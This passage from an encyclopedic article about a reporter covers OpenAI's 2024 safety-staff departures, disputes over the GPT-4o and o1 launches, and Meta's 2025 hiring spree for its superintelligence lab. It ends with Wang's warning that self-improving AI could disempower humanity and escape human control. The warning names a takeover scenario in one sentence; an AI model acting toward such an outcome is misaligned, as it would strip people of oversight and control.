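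OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that same month. The Mendocino Voice, in its account of the trial, dates the closure to late 2024, but it seems to have confused the team with the AGI Readiness team, which worked on the risks of AGI and closed that autumn.

In August John Schulman, another co-founder, also went to Anthropic. He said he wanted to concentrate on safety research and "hands on technical work", which is not necessarily a complaint about OpenAI. Altman thanked him and credited him with much of OpenAI's early strategy, The Verge reported.

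Later that month, Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AGI safety had left. By October, Kahn and colleagues wrote, without citing a source, that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned. The two groups are not quite the same, since some safety researchers may work on current products rather than AGI. The figure is one insider's estimate and doesn't show why each person left.

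Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was splitting his staff among other teams, and linked his exit to problems over publishing research. Rosie Campbell, a team member, left at the end of the year because she saw no other role at OpenAI that would let her do the work she wanted. She testified in 2026 that it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without such work. Under cross-examination, she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

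### The September 2024 investigation

Murati announced her resignation on 25 September 2024. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, resigned the same day. OpenAI was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and Altman had told staff he planned to free the for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control.

The Journal published a long investigation two days later. More than 20 researchers and executives had left that year, according to Slashdot's summary, which keeps the Journal's headline, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, and Altman's promotional travel had reportedly left him detached from daily operations. The Journal also reported that executives had feared the company might collapse after Sutskever left.

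Slashdot credits the investigation only to the newspaper, and the investigation's author has not been confirmed. Hagey wrote the book excerpt. No byline or contributor credit for Bobrowsky has been found on either piece.

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Fortune, confirmed parts of the Journal's account with several sources of their own and added detail. OpenAI wanted to show GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images, on 13 May, the day before Google's developer conference. The safety teams had nine days to test it and worked shifts of more than 20 hours. They begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not move.

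The safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe to release, but the team had not finished or checked all its tests by launch day. According to one source, a researcher later found that the model might pose a "high" risk on persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI's policy ruled out releasing any model rated that high. The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw, that the correct rating was "medium", and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

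Without the test data, outsiders cannot tell who was right about persuasion. The complaint about the schedule is stronger because it doesn't depend on how dangerous GPT-4o was. OpenAI said only its safety and readiness processes determined its release dates, but a launch one day before Google's event is hard to explain as a coincidence. Fortune's sources were anonymous current and former employees, some of whom may also have talked to the Journal.

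Staff raised similar objections to o1, a model for reasoning tasks that OpenAI released on 12 September. One source told Fortune that many of the teams under Murati thought it was not ready, and that Altman overruled them because he wanted to impress investors. The post-training team, which Zoph had led, was still working after the release to make o1 more helpful and safer. Two OpenAI directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the launch as an example of rigorous evaluation.

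### Why the executives left

Murati, McGrew and Zoph all resigned, but none of them is on record as doing so over safety. Murati's spokesperson said that she was "coming off big wins" and felt it was time to step away, and denied that stress or management problems had played any part. Altman told staff that the three had decided to leave "independently and amicably" and that OpenAI had announced the departures together to allow a smooth handover. He added that such changes are not usually so abrupt, but that "we are not a normal company".

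Colleagues offered other explanations. Some employees suspected Altman considered Murati disloyal after the events of November 2023, and others thought investors did. She also had to handle complaints about Brockman, who joined projects uninvited and messaged staff at all hours. Brockman began a sabbatical in August. The Journal reported that Altman had told him to take time off, while OpenAI said the decision was entirely his own. Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, wrote that he and Zoph had "a fierce conflict about compute" during the development of o1, a dispute over computing power rather than safety.

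Some who left objected publicly to OpenAI's direction. Besides Leike, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, who had resigned in May, wrote after Murati's exit that freeing the business from the nonprofit's oversight would be a step in the wrong direction. According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell told the court that during her years at OpenAI it had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. Some employees who stayed told Fortune that they expected fewer conflicts without colleagues they considered too academic or too worried about safety.

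## Reporting on Meta's recruitment of AI researchers

Bobrowsky had covered Meta for about six months when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting researchers from OpenAI and other AI companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had helped get Altman reinstated by threatening to leave together for Microsoft. In 2025, Zuckerberg approached OpenAI employees individually or in small groups and offered some of them more than almost any technology company had ever paid a new employee.

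Bobrowsky is credited on four Journal stories from that summer. Bobrowsky wrote the first, a 22 June story about Zuckerberg's recruiting, with Berber Jin and Ben Cohen. Bobrowsky has the only byline on the stories about the new lab's announcement on 30 June and about one of its teams in August. The news aggregator Techmeme also credits Bobrowsky alone for a report on three OpenAI researchers, in a listing copied by GenZ News' *Sources*.

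The Journal's story about "The List", Zuckerberg's compilation of the researchers he most wanted, is harder to attribute. A republished copy, Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025), has no byline. A blog post, Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, credits the story to Cohen "et al", so he had co-authors, but no source confirms that Bobrowsky was one of them. Nor does any source confirm that she co-wrote the Journal's reports on Meta's pursuit of Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company.

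### How Meta built the lab

Zuckerberg was trying to recover from setbacks in spring 2025. Meta released its Llama 4 language model in April, and critics accused the company of gaming a leaderboard to make the model look better than it was. Meta then delayed a larger model. Bobrowsky, Jin and Cohen described these problems in the opening of their story, which OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg Leads AI Recruitment Blitz Armed With $100 Million Pay Packages* reproduces. Some of Meta's own researchers removed Llama 4 from their LinkedIn profiles, according to the story on The List.

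In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, and received a 49% nonvoting stake. eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* reported that Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal. Zuckerberg put him in charge of a new group to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans.

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He emailed and messaged hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. One thought the message was a hoax and did not reply for several days. Zuckerberg read research papers to find candidates for a team of about 50, and discussed them with two Meta executives in a group chat called "Recruiting Party". Many candidates accepted invitations to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe.

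The first recruits included Jack Rae of Google DeepMind and Johan Schalkwyk of the voice start-up Sesame AI, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2025). On 25 June Bobrowsky reported that Meta had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from OpenAI. The three had worked together at Google DeepMind before setting up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024. Bobrowsky cited people familiar with the matter, and an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that the researchers had left, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. Beyer then confirmed on X that they were joining Meta.

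Two days later Meta signed four more OpenAI researchers: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Fortune (2025) reported that Yu had led OpenAI's Perception team.

On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that named 11 recruits. Wang became chief AI officer, and former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman took charge of AI products. Fortune (2025) counted five people from OpenAI among the 11. eWeek counted seven, plus two from Google DeepMind and one each from Anthropic and Sesame. eWeek's count is probably right, because it accounts for all 11.

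### The pay figures

Reporters and executives gave very different figures for what Meta was offering:

- Altman said Zuckerberg had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, disputed this at a company meeting. The Decoder reported his reply that only a small group of leaders had received very high offers, and that these were complex packages rather than simple cash bonuses. Beyer wrote that he and his two colleagues "did not get 100M".
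- Bloomberg reported a multiyear contract worth $200 million for an engineer who had led Apple's AI models team. Apple did not respond when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) asked for comment.
- The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, would receive $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeated the figure.
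- Wired reported packages of as much as $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called such statements false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.
- The Journal reported an offer of up to $1.5 billion over six years to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Meta called that figure "ridiculous", as The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* recounted.

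Altman had reason to overstate Meta's offers, because a figure of $100 million would let him present the people who stayed at OpenAI as more committed to its work than to money. Meta had reason to understate them, because its thousands of other AI staff were earning far less than the new recruits and might want more. The sums also depend on what is counted. Fortune reported that most of the pay would be in equity, although the venture investor Deedy Das claimed Zuckerberg was also negotiating more than $10 million a year in cash for candidates from the big AI labs.

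Even the disputed figures are not absurd by Meta's standards. Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year, about what Tim Cook earned as Apple's chief executive in 2024, but Meta planned to invest around $70 billion in AI in 2025. Paying each member of a 50-person team $20 million a year would have cost $1 billion, less than 2% of that budget. The story on The List made a similar point, that even these researchers looked cheap compared with data centres.

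### Who refused, and how OpenAI responded

Meta made offers to dozens of OpenAI researchers. By the end of June, the reports and Zuckerberg's memo had named at most ten who accepted, so most apparently had not. Zuckerberg failed to hire Ilya Sutskever, who by then was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and would not sell it to Meta. He also failed to hire Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Bill Peebles, who had co-led the team behind its video generator Sora. Das said that several researchers had chosen jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic over Zuckerberg's offers.

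Money was only part of the candidates' decision. People familiar with their views told Bobrowsky, Jin and Cohen that some hesitated because of Meta's weak results and because repeated restructuring had left them unsure who was in charge of what. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley professor whose former students work at several of the labs, told the Journal that his students had wanted to solve interesting problems, not become millionaires, and that only large companies could give them enough computing power.

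OpenAI still had to pay more to keep people. It offered large packages of its own, and Bosworth said Altman was countering Meta's offers. The company also told staff it was "recalibrating" pay, according to an Entrepreneur headline that Shibu linked in *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Altman was already used to courting researchers in person and had invited potential hires to dinner or poker at his San Francisco house.

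The departures make the employees' letter of November 2023 look less like proof of loyalty to OpenAI. The Journal's reporters found that top researchers compared offers, shared information and sometimes negotiated as a group, because they were more loyal to one another than to any company. For example, the three researchers who opened OpenAI's Zurich office had all come from Google DeepMind, and all three left for Meta about half a year after the office opened. In 2023 the same habit of moving together had helped Altman, because the staff took his side against the board.

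None of this shows that the recruits were unhappy with Altman. Fortune noted that the OpenAI staff named in Zuckerberg's memo left within weeks of *The OpenAI Files*, a report critical of the company's leadership. But Meta was making its offers at the same time, and those are a simpler explanation. Reuters' *Meta poaches three OpenAI researchers, WSJ reports* (2025) likewise placed the Zurich departures days after Altman publicly accused Meta of trying to poach his employees.

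### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati launched Thinking Machines in February 2025, five months after she resigned from OpenAI. She started with about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI. Barret Zoph, who had resigned on the same day as Murati, was a co-founder, and John Schulman joined after a short stay at Anthropic. By July the company had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation but had not released a product.

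Zuckerberg tried to buy Thinking Machines. Murati refused, and he then tried to recruit more than a dozen of its engineers, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. Tulloch was the most prominent of them. He told colleagues in October 2025 that he was leaving for Meta, and a Thinking Machines spokesperson said he had personal reasons. Meta reportedly offered him $1.5 billion, but he may have accepted a different amount.

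Tulloch had already spent 11 years at Meta. He left in 2023 and worked at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines. Calcalist wrote that he left Meta to co-found Thinking Machines, but the company did not exist yet. He resigned from Meta again in 2026 without giving a reason. OpenAI also recruited from Murati's company, rehiring Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, in January 2026.

Murati also gave herself much more protection from her board than Altman had in 2023. The Information reported that her board vote is weighted so that she always has a majority. Four directors could remove Altman because he had only one of six votes. Murati's directors could not vote her out without her consent, even if they had complaints like the ones she once made about Altman.

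### Reorganisations and job cuts

In early August 2025 Bobrowsky reported on TBD Lab (short for "to be determined"), where many of Meta's expensive recruits were working. According to PYMNTS's summary of the story, *Meta’s New TBD Lab to Lead Development of Next Llama*, the team was leading work on the next version of Llama and helping Meta's other AI groups with new releases and AI agents, which carry out tasks for users.

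Within two weeks Meta was reorganising again. Huang reported for The Information, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, that the company would split the lab into four groups, including TBD Lab. Fortune (2025) described expected executive departures and at least one team closure. These changes supported the concerns candidates had in June about who was in charge.

In October Meta cut 600 jobs from the lab. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left the following month to start his own company.

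Bobrowsky described a much larger cut in 2026 on *The Journal*, the newspaper's podcast. Meta planned to eliminate about 8,000 jobs and cancel 6,000 open roles while spending more on AI. Canceling the open roles would not reduce its existing payroll, since they were unfilled.

Meta's total costs rose despite the cuts. Meta (2026) reported costs and expenses of $51.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 68% from a year earlier. Revenue grew by 26%, and operating income fell by 37%.

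Meta's lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and it placed in the top five on benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zuckerberg called a later model, Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model". Meta had therefore caught up considerably since Llama 4, although it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the recruits and how much from the computing power Meta bought for them.

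### Safety and governance at Meta

The recruiting stories contain little about either subject. The story about The List describes how AI companies protect trade secrets from spies and competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI kept researchers on restricted floors, often with the blinds drawn, and Safe Superintelligence asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container. The story does not discuss how Meta would test a superintelligent system or who could stop its release.

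Other outlets' summaries of Bobrowsky's stories are also about pay, products and who reports to whom. These stories are a poor source on Meta's safety work, so its absence from them doesn't mean Meta did none.

Unlike OpenAI in 2023, Meta is not controlled by a nonprofit. Analysts told Fortune in August 2025 that Meta's investors mainly wanted products that would hold users' attention and sell more advertising, and saw superintelligent models as a way to achieve this. Researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI were leaving a company whose directors had put its mission ahead of its investors for five days in 2023.

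In November 2026, Wang warned that superintelligence could disempower humanity or cause its extinction, and said "we should not be okay with a handover of society to AI". He also said it was hard to imagine humans keeping control if AI systems could improve themselves without limits.
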